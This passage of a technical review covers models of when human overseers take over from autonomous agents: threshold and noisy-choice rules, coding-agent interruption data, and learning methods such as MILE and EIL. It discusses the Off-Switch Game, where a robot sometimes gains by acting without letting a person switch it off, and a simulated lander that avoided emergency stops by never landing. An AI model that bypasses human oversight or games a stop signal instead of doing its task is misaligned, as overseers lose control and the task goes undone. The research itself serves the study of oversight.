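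Another explanation is that watching a machine drive lowers a person's arousal, so the same evidence has less effect. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues modelled this by refitting the gain, which fell from 4.8 to 1.6. This version scored somewhat better on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, mainly because the other version predicted too little variation between drivers. However, it also predicted a clearly shorter delay when the van braked harder, and the test for that effect was not significant. The researchers did not measure arousal, and they note that both explanations could be true.

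At the cart's corner, the two explanations can give the same result. An overseer who expects the cart to go fast, worth 8.0, notices only the further loss of 1.5 when it cuts the corner, and takes over after six steps instead of two. An overseer who expects the best driving but weights every gap by 0.6 also takes over after six steps, because 0.6 × 2.5 is 1.5. The first overseer is comparing the cart with its usual behaviour, a reference point that the floor, gap and ratio rules leave out. If the cart's driving gets worse gradually, this overseer's expectations may fall too.

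Expectations can change quickly in the other direction, as a single failure seems to have made drivers warier. They braked sooner at the second failure of the adaptive system than at the first, and no such change appeared under ordinary cruise control. The experiment may understate the delay in ordinary driving, since every participant had already braked behind the van during the first drive and had used the adaptive system for only a few minutes before it failed.

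### Parents and children

A driver who knows what adaptive cruise control should do can quickly tell when it has failed. An overseer of an unfamiliar agent has to learn how capable it is while deciding whether to step in. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models this problem for a parent watching a child struggle with a task.

The child tries once a second, and succeeds each time with a fixed probability that the parent doesn't know. The parent starts with a belief about that probability and lowers it after every failure. If the child succeeds, the parent receives a reward R, which includes whatever the child gains from having done it alone. A takeover completes the task for a smaller reward T. Each second of waiting costs c. Writing P for the chance of success that the parent currently believes in, the value of waiting is

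−c + P × R + (1 − P) × (value of the situation after one more failure)

and the parent takes over when this is less than T.

The recursion has a simple solution. Each failure lowers P, and a success ends the task, so once waiting stops being worthwhile it never becomes worthwhile again. The parent should therefore take over as soon as

P < c/(R − T)

This is a minimum threshold on the believed chance of success instead of on action value. It depends only on what the parent wants and what is lost by waiting.

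A parent who starts with a 10% estimate might reason as if they had already seen one success and nine failures. One more failure would lower the estimate to 1/11. With R − T = 1 and c = 0.05, the floor is 5%, and the parent takes over after 11 failures. If the difference in value between the child's success and a takeover doubles, so that R − T = 2, the floor is 2.5% and the parent waits for 31 failures. For a child whose true chance of success is 5% a second, this longer wait reduces the probability of a takeover from about 57% to 20%.

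To test the predictions, Shachnai and colleagues had 60 parents and their four- and five-year-olds put hockey clothes on the child, a task with 11 steps. They had measured how hard each step was in a preliminary study, where 20 other children did the steps alone. Half the parents read a note saying that dressing teaches children useful skills, and the other half read that it would improve the museum visit. Parents took over more on harder steps, when they thought their child less capable, and when the note did not mention learning. Difficulty made a clear difference among parents who doubted their child's skill, but no detectable difference among those who were confident in it.

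A model with beliefs, difficulty and a learning reward reproduced these patterns, while versions without beliefs or without difficulty lost some of them. The comparison was mostly qualitative, and the model's fit was helped by the formula Shachnai and colleagues chose to turn a parent's rating of the child into a starting belief, which makes doubtful parents extremely pessimistic. Parents also gave the rating after the dressing, so some may have rated their child lower because they had just had to step in so often.

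Still, the experiment shows that the stakes of letting someone try can change how soon a person takes over. An engineer testing whether a robot can recover from a mistake has a reason to wait that an operator with a delivery deadline lacks. A single tolerance will not describe a person who does both jobs. The rule at least responds to a lack of progress, which a threshold on single actions can overlook. This fits the observation by Teegavarapu and colleagues that people tended to step in when a robot had stalled.

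### Interruptions of coding agents

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. Records from software agents now show how people oversee machines over much longer periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software. A user gives the agent a task, and it reads files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. By default the user must approve each action, but they can let the agent approve its own.

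People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Growing trust should mean fewer takeovers if nothing else changes, yet interruptions became more common too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the agent's next stop.)

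Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users oversee the agent differently. A newcomer who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Two users with the same tolerance could therefore interrupt at different rates. Experienced users might also recognise trouble sooner, or set tasks in which more can go wrong, and Anthropic found that people interrupt more often on complex tasks. It is therefore impossible to tell from the rates alone whether anyone's tolerance changed.

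The reasons for interrupting are more informative about the threshold rule. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which suits an accumulation model better than a threshold on single actions. In 7% of cases the user had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they were changing their request. The agent need not have done anything badly in these cases, so treating every interruption as a value gap above B would misclassify at least some of this 19%. The percentages are approximate because Claude itself sorted the interruptions by reason, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the conversations.

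*SWE-chat* (2026) covers a separate collection of coding sessions and mostly confirms that interruptions are rare. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it, and the rate was stable over time. That doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about experience, because the average can stay stable if newcomers join while established users change their behavior.

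In the same data, users corrected the agent after roughly 46% of prompts, once its turn had finished. In many of those turns, they had let it work to the end without interrupting. Some probably hadn't been watching, and others may have seen the problem but found it easier to wait. A log of interruptions alone would show no objection in these turns, so a threshold model fitted to that log would treat the agent's actions as good enough.

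## Choosing between a fixed threshold and a noisy one

The basic threshold rule does not allow for error by the overseer, who takes over with probability 1 if the gap exceeds the tolerance and with probability 0 otherwise. Pronovost and colleagues describe an overseer more generally, by a function that gives the probability of a takeover for every state and action. A deterministic rule is the special case in which that function takes only the values 0 and 1.

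Suppose the cart goes fast in ten half-second steps, each with a gap of 1.0, and the overseer takes over in one of them. A hard rule with B = 1.5 gives that takeover a probability of zero. Since the probability of a whole log is the product of the probabilities of its entries, the whole log then has probability zero, however well the model fits the other entries. Lowering B to 0.8 would explain the takeover but make the nine steps without one impossible, and no other value of B explains both. The modeller has to discard the takeover as a mistake or let the overseer's judgment vary.

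### The probit form

Suppose, as in the signal detection example, that the overseer's impression of the gap varies around the true gap with a standard deviation σ, the noise scale, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. The overseer takes over when the error exceeds B − g. A normal error is as likely to exceed B − g as to fall below g − B, so

P(takeover) = P(error > B − g) = Φ((g − B)/σ)

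Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The noisy threshold is a probit model. When the gap equals the tolerance, the takeover probability is 50% whatever the value of σ. As σ shrinks, the curve becomes steeper and approaches the fixed threshold.

The signal detection example used σ = 0.75. An overseer with less noisy judgement might have σ = 0.5, which gives the probabilities in the third column below. The last two columns show variants of the formula, which are explained on the following pages.

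| Cart's action | Gap g | Probit, σ = 0.5 | Logistic, s = 0.29 | Probit with 2% false alarms and 5% misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and wide | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Steady | 0.4 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Fast | 1.0 | 16% | 15% | 17% |
| Cut the corner | 2.5 | 98% | 97% | 93% |

A takeover on "fast" is now unusual but possible. If the errors at different steps are independent, the chance of no takeover in ten steps is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%. The chance of exactly one is about 34%, so the log that no hard rule could produce is unsurprising for this overseer.

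The chance of ten silences is 18% if the overseer's errors are independent from step to step, but 84% if the error stays the same for all ten steps, as it would if it came from the overseer's mood that morning. Errors in impressions half a second apart are probably partly correlated. A modeller who assumes independence will read ten silences as stronger evidence of approval than they are.

The formula also doesn't show where the noise comes from. An overseer who judged every gap perfectly, but whose tolerance varied around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, would take over with the same probabilities. If the judgment and the tolerance vary independently, their variances add up to σ².

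Noise also makes the model easier to fit. Most learning methods improve a model by small adjustments, based on how the fit changes when an estimated value changes slightly. Under the hard rule, reducing the gap for "fast" from 1.0 to 0.9 leaves the probability of a takeover at zero, so the fit doesn't change. Under the probit rule, the probability falls from 16% to 12%, and the resulting change in fit shows which way to adjust the estimate.

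### The logistic form

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) reaches almost the same curve from a different starting point. It treats every kind of human feedback as a choice between options, even when nobody lists them. A person beside an off switch can press it or do nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot following its route so far and then standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the route the robot was about to take.

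The person chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its reward). This is the Boltzmann model, and β, the rationality coefficient, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For the cart, suppose that silence is worth Q(s,a) and a takeover is worth Q(s,a*) − B, with the tolerance acting as the price of stepping in. Then

P(takeover) = 1/(1 + exp(−(g − B)/s))

where s = 1/β. This is the logistic form. Jeon and colleagues show that when β is very large, only the best option keeps any appreciable probability, and the choice turns into a constraint: stopping must have been worth at least as much as continuing. The hard rule is therefore the limit of the logistic model as well as of the probit. Their argument for the exponential shape is that it is the most random pattern of choice available to someone whose choices fall short of the best by a given amount on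 average. The shape then adds no further assumption about how the person decides.

With s = 0.29, the logistic curve stays close to the probit curve with σ = 0.5 at the cart's corner, but the two differ more at extreme gaps. At a gap of 4, the probability of silence is about 1 in 3.5 million under the probit model and about 1 in 5,500 under the logistic model. One unexplained silence during a disaster would therefore distort a probit fit much more than a logistic one.

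Whether the overseer's threshold is fixed or noisy can also change what the agent should do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Being switched off is worth 0, and the robot wants whatever is best for the person. A perfectly rational person stops the robot exactly when the action is worth less than 0, which is a floor rule. If the person is noisily rational, the probability that they stop it follows the logistic form.

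If the robot knows that its action is worth 1, it loses nothing by asking a rational person, who always lets it proceed. A noisy person with s = 1 lets it proceed only 73% of the time, so asking is worth 0.73, while acting at once is worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler would be a very poor judge of when to press the switch. If the robot instead thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, acting at once is worth 0 on average, while asking is worth 0.5 with the rational person and 0.23 with the noisy one. Asking is better here because the person knows something the robot doesn't.

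### Constant rates of false alarms and misses

In both curves, mistakes become rarer as the gap moves away from the tolerance. Some mistakes don't behave like this. An overseer may knock the joystick, or take over because they want to drive the next stretch themselves, as some users of coding agents do. They may also be looking at their phone when the cart cuts the corner. Two constant rates cover these cases:

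P(takeover) = f + (1 − f − λ) × Φ((g − B)/σ)

The false-alarm rate f is the chance that the overseer takes over however good the agent's action is. The miss rate λ is the chance that the overseer doesn't take over however bad the action is, like the chance of inattention in the earlier model of lapses. With f = 2% and λ = 5%, the probability of a takeover starts at 2% and levels off at 95% as the action gets worse. In the last column of the table, these constant rates hardly affect "fast", which is near the threshold, but they make takeovers on "slow and wide" about 16 times as likely.

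The formula comes from experiments on perception. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* uses its logistic form to fit how often people report seeing a spot of light at different intensities. The researchers included a false-alarm rate, capped at 5%, and a miss rate, capped at 1%, to keep a few stray answers from distorting the rest of the curve, not to study the rates themselves.

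An error on an easy case can come from noise rather than a constant miss rate, just as someone with poor eyesight makes mistakes on easy cases. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts only errors that persist at the far ends of the curve, and adds lapse rates to a fit only when a statistical comparison justifies them. Noise alone can also explain why the cart's overseer misses a cut corner, since with σ = 0.5 and no lapses the overseer still misses 2% of them.

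The constant rates apply to every step, so a modeller has to choose them with the step length in mind. At two decisions a second, a false-alarm rate of 2% means a needless takeover about every 25 seconds. An overseer who steps in for no reason once an hour at that pace has a rate of about 1 in 7,200.

A model can also use the constant rates alone. The programmed overseer of Luo and colleagues combines a hard threshold with error rates of 5% on either side. Every log then has a nonzero probability, but a takeover is as likely on "fast" as on "slow and wide", at 5%, so the model can't represent an overseer who finds speed a little worrying. Teegavarapu and colleagues also use two constant rates, set from how often their participants took over. They put a fixed threshold on the robot's recent progress, and the takeover probability jumps from the lower rate to the higher one when progress falls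 below it.

### How much noise to assume

Suppose a modeller wants to know whether the cart's overseer is tolerant (B = 1.5) or strict (B = 0.5), and the only evidence is one takeover on "fast".

| Assumed σ | Probability if B = 1.5 | Probability if B = 0.5 | Odds for "strict" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 3.5 million | almost 100% | 3.5 million to 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 98% | 43 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 84% | 5 to 1 |
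| 5 | 46% | 54% | 1.2 to 1 |

If the overseer is in fact tolerant with σ = 0.5, the takeover was a slight overreaction. A modeller who assumed σ = 0.1 would be almost certain, wrongly, that the overseer is not tolerant. One who assumed σ = 5 would learn almost nothing from the takeover, but could still correct the estimate with more data.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that when a person makes a mistake, the probability the Boltzmann model gives to that choice under the person's true reward falls exponentially as the assumed rationality rises. When a person makes no mistakes, no other reward fits their choices better than the true one, whatever level of rationality is assumed. They therefore recommend assuming too much noise rather than too little when a good estimate of rationality isn't available.

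They estimate β by calibration, asking a person to give feedback as if some known reward were the person's own and then finding the β that best explains the answers. In simulated grid worlds, they used four known rewards with five pieces of feedback for each. When the simulated people were very noisy, learning with the fitted β did much better than learning with the customary β = 1, and about as well as with the true value. The feedback included emergency stops, but unlike with the cart, the simulated person saw the robot's whole planned route and picked the point at which it should end.

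Real mistakes can be systematic. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who were short-sighted about later consequences, and fitting β improved the results even though the noise model was wrong. Fitting β did not help when people were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. An overseer who always overestimates the danger at corners may be a similar case, since their takeovers would look like a consistent preference rather than noise.

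In one study, seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes, which was easy. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Nobody pressed a stop button, so the study offers no direct evidence about takeovers, but it does give a reason to use separate noise levels for different kinds of feedback. An overseer may find it easier to notice trouble than to steer out of it.

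### MILE: a noisy overseer inside a learning method

Korkmaz and Bıyık built the probit rule into MILE. Their model of the overseer has one part for what the person would do with the controls and another for whether they take control.

The person's intended action, the one they would take if they took over, follows a Boltzmann model with β = 1, so its probability is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). At the cart's corner, this gives 47% for slow and wide, 32% for steady, 17% for fast and 4% for cutting the corner. MILE's overseer is an expert who would usually drive well and occasionally cut the corner.

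The overseer compares this intended action with the average value of what they expect from the robot, as before. For an intended action a,

P(takeover given a) = Φ(Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a′) − c)

where a′ ranges over the actions they expect and c is the effort of stepping in, which does the job of the tolerance B. Averaging over the intended actions gives the probability of a takeover in that state:

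P(takeover) = sum over a of P(a intended) × P(takeover given a)

The earlier overseer gave the cart a 20% chance of cutting the corner, which made the average 8.18. With c = 1.5, the chance of a takeover is 25% if the overseer intends to go slow and wide, 14% if they intend to keep steady, and 5% or less otherwise. The weighted total is 17%, and it rises to 50% if they put the chance of a cut corner at 70%.

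Korkmaz and Bıyık calculate the probability that the person takes over and performs a particular action by multiplying the probability of intending that action by the total probability of a takeover. This simplifies their model, in which people are more likely to step in when they have a better alternative in mind. At the corner, the full model implies that 69% of takeovers would be to go slow and wide, while the product leaves that figure at 47%.

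#### Replacing values with log-probabilities

So far the model needs Q, which the robot doesn't know. The Boltzmann assumption removes it. Taking the logarithm of exp(Q(s,a)) divided by its sum over all actions, and subtracting the same expression for another action a′, cancels the sum and leaves

ln P(a intended) − ln P(a′ intended) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

At the corner, the difference in value between going slow and wide and cutting the corner is 2.5, which equals ln 0.472 − ln 0.039. The takeover formula can therefore use differences in log-probability in place of differences in value. This means MILE needs only a network that outputs the probabilities of the overseer's actions, and doesn't have to estimate a reward or value function. A summary from the MILE team's university, USC, describes a takeover in this model as a preference for the person's own policy over the robot's.

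The substitution depends heavily on the Boltzmann assumption. It implies a large gap in value between actions wherever the person acts very consistently, because the other actions are then improbable. That is right if people are careful where a lot is at stake, but someone may also always put cups down with the handle to the right out of habit. The model would then treat a handle on the left as a serious loss and wrongly predict a takeover.

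#### What a noise scale of one assumes

The takeover formula contains no σ, which is equivalent to setting σ = 1 in the units of Q. The Boltzmann model has already fixed those units, since a difference of 1 in value makes the better action e (about 2.7) times as likely to be the intended one. With σ = 1, an overseer with a tolerance of 1.5 who always compared the cart's action with the best action would take over on "fast" 31% of the time and fail to take over on 16% of cut corners.

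Doubling all the values, along with c, would halve the noise relative to the gaps and restore the probabilities for σ = 0.5. It would also raise the chance of intending to go slow and wide from 47% to 63%. The model therefore ties the accuracy of the overseer's judgment to the accuracy of their driving. It can't describe a person who spots every mistake but steers badly, which is the overseer Luo and colleagues had in mind.

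Korkmaz and Bıyık kept σ = 1 only for their simplest task. They set c and σ by hand for each task because the networks for different tasks produce log-probabilities on different scales.

| Task | c | σ | Takeover probability when the gap is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 3 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Pressing a button | 150 | 200 | 23% |
| Opening a drawer | 60 | 75 | 21% |
| Inserting a peg (simulated) | 75 | 175 | 33% |
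| Inserting a block (real robot) | 70 | 100 | 24% |

The last column is calculated from Φ(−c/σ). The lunar lander chooses from a short list of actions, while the robot arms choose continuous movements, whose log-probabilities can differ greatly. If one control is normally distributed, a movement 20 standard deviations from the mean has a log-probability 200 lower than the mean does.

On the arm tasks, these settings describe an overseer who takes over in a fifth to a third of steps even when they expect the robot to do as well as they would. No one is likely to supervise like that deliberately. The settings keep the predicted probabilities smooth enough to train on, so they aren't measurements of human tolerance or noise.

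#### Training

MILE trains two networks together, the robot's policy and a mental model that predicts what the overseer expects from the robot. The policy also represents the overseer's intended actions, because the robot is meant to learn to act as the overseer would. After training, only the policy controls the robot.

For tasks with a short list of actions, "no takeover" becomes one more option on the list, and training raises the probability of whatever the log contains. For continuous movements, training minimises

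J = 0.5 × J₁ + 0.5 × J₂

The takeover loss, J₁, is the negative log of the probability that the model gave, at each step, to what the overseer did, whether taking over or staying silent. If the model gives a takeover a 17% probability, staying silent adds 0.19 to the loss and taking over adds 1.77. J₂ is the negative log-probability of the overseer's corrective actions under the policy, so it applies only after takeovers. J₁ adjusts both networks, while J₂ adjusts only the policy.

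Silences therefore train the policy too, indirectly, through J₁. The robot's actual action doesn't appear in J₁ because, in the model, the overseer decides without seeing it. A silence pushes the policy towards the actions that the mental model predicts for the robot, and it also pushes the mental model towards actions the policy favours. Either change makes the silence more likely, so a silence can occur because the robot was doing well or because the overseer overrated it. Korkmaz and Bıyık gave the mental model a sensible start with real people by showing each of them three runs of the robot beforehand and training the mental model on the same runs.

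#### Results

In simulation, trained networks acted as the overseers and used MILE's rule to decide when to step in, with c set so that takeovers occupied less than 30% of the time. After one round of 15 episodes, MILE did best or tied for best on all four tasks. The other methods included HG-DAgger, Luo and colleagues' method, and two methods that copy both the overseer's corrections and the robot's own actions when the overseer doesn't step in, with different weights. All the methods received the same number of takeovers.

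A longer test on the drawer and peg tasks ran for 20 rounds of one episode each. MILE matched its supervising expert's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it. The copying methods mostly fell short. They became competitive on the drawer task when they also received complete expert demonstrations, but levelled off near the expert's success rate. These results show that MILE learns efficiently when overseers behave as it assumes, which the simulation guaranteed.

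The test on a real robot did not have that guarantee. An arm had to use camera images to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole of a wooden box. A policy trained on 120 human demonstrations couldn't complete the task. A person then supervised it for six rounds of three runs each, taking over when they wanted. After four rounds, which Korkmaz and Bıyık count as 12 runs with takeovers, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the copying methods barely improved.

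Ten people aged 20 to 28 also supervised the same task, without being told how often to intervene. They were in control around 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a rule that always predicts no intervention, which would be right 60% to 70% of the time, and better than a plain neural network trained on the earlier rounds. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

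The plain network had very little data, so beating it shows that some built-in structure helps. The study didn't test a hard threshold, or one with constant error rates, so it is unclear whether the probit curve was the part that helped. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current state, although people may wait to see whether a robot recovers, and that it assumes the overseer's picture of the robot is accurate.

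### When a hard rule is enough

A fixed threshold is adequate when a computer applies it. The teacher networks of Xue and colleagues estimate the gap and compare it with a set number, so the estimate fully determines when they take over. Their bound on the loss from shared driving relies on this, because it assumes that the student never drives with a gap above B. A probit overseer would sometimes let the student drive with a gap above B, so the bound would need an extra term.

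A fixed threshold can also roughly describe a person when the behaviours of interest lie far from the tolerance. If the cart only kept steady or cut the corner, the overseer with σ = 0.5 would depart from the fixed rule in about 2% of steps. A learner can then keep the fixed threshold and apply a finite penalty for each violation, as hinge losses do, so that one stray takeover does not give the whole log zero probability.

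A model needs noise to estimate a real person's tolerance from a long log. With a hard rule, a modeller might set B just below the smallest gap that ever led to a takeover. The same overseer has a 74% chance of taking over at least once in a thousand steps of driving slow and wide, or about eight minutes. A single such takeover would push the estimate of B below zero, and a longer log would make one more likely. The probit model improves with more data, and it uses the frequency of takeovers at each gap, which carries information about the size of the gap that a hard rule ignores.

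The noisy model has up to four parameters to fit (B, σ, f and λ), and a few dozen takeovers won't determine all of them. Fixing f and λ at small values, as the eyesight researchers nearly did with their caps, protects the fit against accidents and has little downside. If σ also has to be guessed, the results of Ghosal and colleagues suggest guessing high.

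## Learning the overseer's values from takeovers and from their absence

A threshold model predicts the log from the overseer's values, and a learner must infer the values from the log. Suppose the learner knows that the cart's overseer follows the basic rule with a tolerance of 1.5. If the cart goes fast and the overseer stays silent, the gap for going fast is at most 1.5. If the cart cuts the corner and the overseer takes over, the gap for cutting is more than 1.5. If the overseer then steers slow and wide, they value that above the other options. Each entry gives an inequality rather than an exact value.

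Spencer and colleagues built a training method on these inequalities, which they published in 2020 and expanded in 2021 under the name Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). They argue that a robot needs the expert's advice everywhere to act optimally everywhere, but that to be good enough it needs only the boundary between what the expert accepts and what they don't, which it can learn much faster.

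### Three sets and three constraints

EIL assumes that the expert leaves the robot alone inside the good-enough region, even when the robot acts differently than the expert would, and takes over as soon as it leaves the region to steer it back. After each drive, the method sorts the log into three sets. The robot's own steps go into a good-enough set, except for a stretch just before the takeover, which goes into a bad set. Choosing the length of that stretch is a separate problem. Everything the expert does while in control goes into a corrective set.

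Training then fits a score, Q̂(s,a), to all three sets, and the robot always takes the action with the highest score. Spencer and colleagues write the score as a cost, so the table below reverses the signs to make higher better. It applies the method to a drive in which the cart chose steady, steady and fast, then cut the corner, and the overseer took over and steered slow and wide for three steps. Only the last step before the takeover is counted as bad.

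| Set | Steps from the cart's drive | Constraint | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough | steady, steady, fast | Q̂(s,a) ≥ F | max(0, F − Q̂(s,a)) |
| Bad | cut the corner | Q̂(s,a) < F | max(0, Q̂(s,a) − F) |
| Corrective | slow and wide, three times | Q̂(s,a) > Q̂(s,a′) for every other action a′ | sum over a′ of max(0, Q̂(s,a′) − Q̂(s,a)) |

The first two constraints have the form of the floor rule, but Spencer and colleagues don't require the score to add up discounted rewards, as an action value usually does. They set F to zero because adding the same constant to F and to every score changes nothing.

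This freedom lets EIL learn from an overseer who follows the gap rule. With F = 0, the score 1.5 − g satisfies every constraint in the table. It gives slow and wide 1.5, steady 1.1, fast 0.5 and cutting the corner −1.0. It also gives 1.5 to waiting behind the van on the blocked pavement, although waiting there is worth less than cutting the corner here. Many other scores satisfy the constraints, so the numbers mean little beyond which side of F they fall on and which action scores highest in each state.

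### From constraints to a loss

Counting the broken constraints would guide training as little as a hard threshold does, because a small change to the score usually leaves the count the same. The hinge losses in the last column solve this because each is zero while its constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation.

Suppose an untrained cart at the corner scores slow and wide at −0.2, steady at 0.3, fast at 0.6 and cutting at 0.9. It cuts the corner because that has the highest score. The overseer takes over, which puts cutting in the bad set and adds a loss of 0.9. The overseer's first corrective step is slow and wide, and each other action adds a loss equal to the amount by which it outscores that step: 0.5 for steady, 0.8 for fast and 1.1 for cutting. With equal weight on both parts, as Spencer and colleagues used, the total loss from this moment is 3.3. Training reduces it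 by lowering the score for cutting and raising the score for slow and wide.

The published losses can be zero for a score that distinguishes nothing. If every action in every state scores exactly F, nothing is on the wrong side of the floor and no action beats another, so the total loss is zero. The usual remedy is a margin m. Good-enough steps must then score at least F + m, bad ones at most F − m, and the corrective action must beat the others by at least m. A margin also ensures that a low average loss means few broken constraints, because each broken constraint adds at least m to the total loss.

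### Retraining on everything so far

EIL alternates between driving and training. The robot acts on its current scores while the expert watches. EIL then adds the new steps to the three sets and fits the scores again to the data from all rounds. After the last round, it keeps the version that did best on a validation test.

Old data matter because every retraining changes how the robot drives. Once the cart has learned to go wide at the corner, new drives contain no cut corners. If it trained only on its latest drives, it could then start cutting the corner again.

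The guarantee for this procedure comes from DAgger's analysis and concerns regret. Average regret is the average loss of successive versions of the learner, each measured on its own drives, minus the average loss of the best single setting chosen in hindsight for all those drives. Suppose four versions of the cart have losses of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.45, and the best fixed setting would have averaged 0.1 on the same four sets of drives. The average regret is then 0.35.

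The theorem says that at least one version, measured on the states that its own driving leads to, satisfies

loss ≤ loss of the best single setting in hindsight + average regret

The bound holds because the best version can't be worse than the average version, and the average is by definition the sum on the right. In the example the bound is 0.45 after four rounds, which is weak, but it improves with more rounds if the losses are convex enough. Retraining on all the data then makes the average regret shrink roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds, so the best version's loss approaches 0.1 or better. Behavioural cloning has no comparable guarantee, because its errors are measured on the expert's drives and not on its own.

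Convexity holds for scores that are weighted sums of features. Spencer and colleagues note that the method also runs on neural networks, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Because the loss is a sum, the theorem also applies to each part separately, which gives three corollaries:

- With only the good-enough and bad sets, the learner gets close to the lowest loss that any setting could reach for staying in the good-enough region. An emergency stop provides enough information for this.
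- With only the corrective set, which is how HG-DAgger learns, the learner gets close to the best possible imitation of recoveries. It may still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding takeovers. In the example with two junctions, a learner that turns left at both has a corrective loss of zero and a floor loss of 2.
- With all three sets, it gets close to the best achievable total.

The emergency-stop corollary is weaker than it may seem. With only a stop button, the cart could not learn which of the three acceptable options at the corner the overseer prefers. A learner can even avoid every stop without doing its task. Pronovost and colleagues simulated an overseer who stopped a lunar lander only when it came down too fast near the ground. A learner trained purely to avoid stops did so by staying away from the ground, and never landed.

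### The toy car, the strict overseer and the inconsistent one

At each step, Spencer and colleagues' one-tenth-scale car chose among 64 short paths of about three metres. A path's score depended on whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, how close it came to obstacles and how far it strayed from a reference route. These four features and a constant each had a weight, so there were only five weights to learn. Every method started from the same very bad weights and one full demonstration. Each round was a run of 10 to 15 metres, down a straight hallway or around a sharp right turn.

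In simulation, the overseer was a program with its own hand-tuned weights and threshold. EIL needed fewer samples to reach a given error than behavioural cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger, whether counting all driving samples or only the expert's. Removing the good-enough and bad sets from EIL turns it into HG-DAgger, so the difference between EIL's results and HG-DAgger's shows what the timing of takeovers added.

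The results were more mixed when a person supervised the real car around the right turn. The first two rows show how much driving each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions. The last two rows describe its driving after 24 rounds, with jerkiness measured by how fast the steering angle changed.

| Measure | Human | HG-DAgger | EIL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
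| Expert samples | – | 223 | 311 | over 1,680 |
| All samples | – | 560 | 1,120 | over 1,680 |
| Jerkiness | 0.0114 | 0.0217 | 0.0135 | 0.0090 |
| Mean distance to obstacles (m) | 0.675 | 0.437 | 0.396 | 0.341 |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as much driving as EIL, the reverse of their order in simulation. But once the cars had learned to avoid collisions, the EIL car steered almost as smoothly as the human, while the HG-DAgger car weaved. Smoothness alone is not enough, since behavioural cloning produced the smoothest car of all and never learned to avoid collisions. The EIL and HG-DAgger cars also both drove much closer to obstacles than the human did. This is unsurprising for EIL, because the first two sets don't reward staying further away once a path is good enough.

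The person watching the real car was told to take over as consistently as possible, based on likely collisions and jerky steering. Each run also lasted only 70 steps, so the absence of a takeover was about as reliable a signal as it can be.

Spencer and colleagues also varied the simulated overseer's threshold over five settings and measured the learner's error after 200 steps. An intermediate threshold worked best. A very strict overseer did most of the driving, which took up much of the overseer's time and left the learner with few mistakes to learn from. A very lenient overseer hardly ever stepped in, so the learner received almost no corrections or criticism.

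Pronovost and colleagues describe a lower tolerance as more informative, because it leaves fewer ways of driving that avoid a takeover. Both claims can be true. A strict overseer's log narrows down the right behaviour more, but it takes more effort per mile to collect and covers fewer of the situations the cart gets into.

In the 2021 version, Spencer and colleagues added an overseer with inconsistent judgement. The learner steered from images in a simulated racing game. The overseer was a trained network that often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger again learned with fewer samples than DAgger at first, but then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues think a novice human might have a similar effect, because inconsistent scoring puts some bad states in the good-enough set and some good ones in the bad set. In the theorem's terms, contradictory labels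 keep the hindsight loss high, and retraining cannot get below it.

This explanation may be incomplete, because the learner used the overseer network's own internal features and so could in principle have copied the overseer's scores exactly, including their inconsistencies. Some of the contradictions may instead have come from marking steps before a takeover as bad when the overseer had scored them as acceptable.

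### Silence as evidence

EIL treats it as certain that the overseer found the action good enough at every silent step outside the marked stretch. Korkmaz and Bıyık object that methods of this kind do not model why the expert stays silent. A Bayesian learner needs such a model because what it infers from a silence depends on how likely the overseer would have been to stay silent if the action had been bad.

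Jeon and colleagues provide the general formula. The learner starts with a probability for each reward function that the person might have, and after each choice by the person it updates:

P(reward | choice) is proportional to P(choice | reward) × P(reward)

Taking over and staying silent are both choices, so both change the learner's beliefs. Jeon and colleagues use the logistic form for P(choice | reward), but the probit form works the same way. Exact updating is often impractical when there are many possible rewards, so some methods approximate it and others look only for the single reward that makes the log most likely.

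Suppose the learner is unsure whether the cart's overseer minds cutting corners. Under a "careful" reward, cutting has a gap of 2.5, as in all the earlier examples. Under a "relaxed" reward, its gap is only 0.4. The cart cuts the corner for one step and the overseer stays silent. With B = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, the probability of silence is

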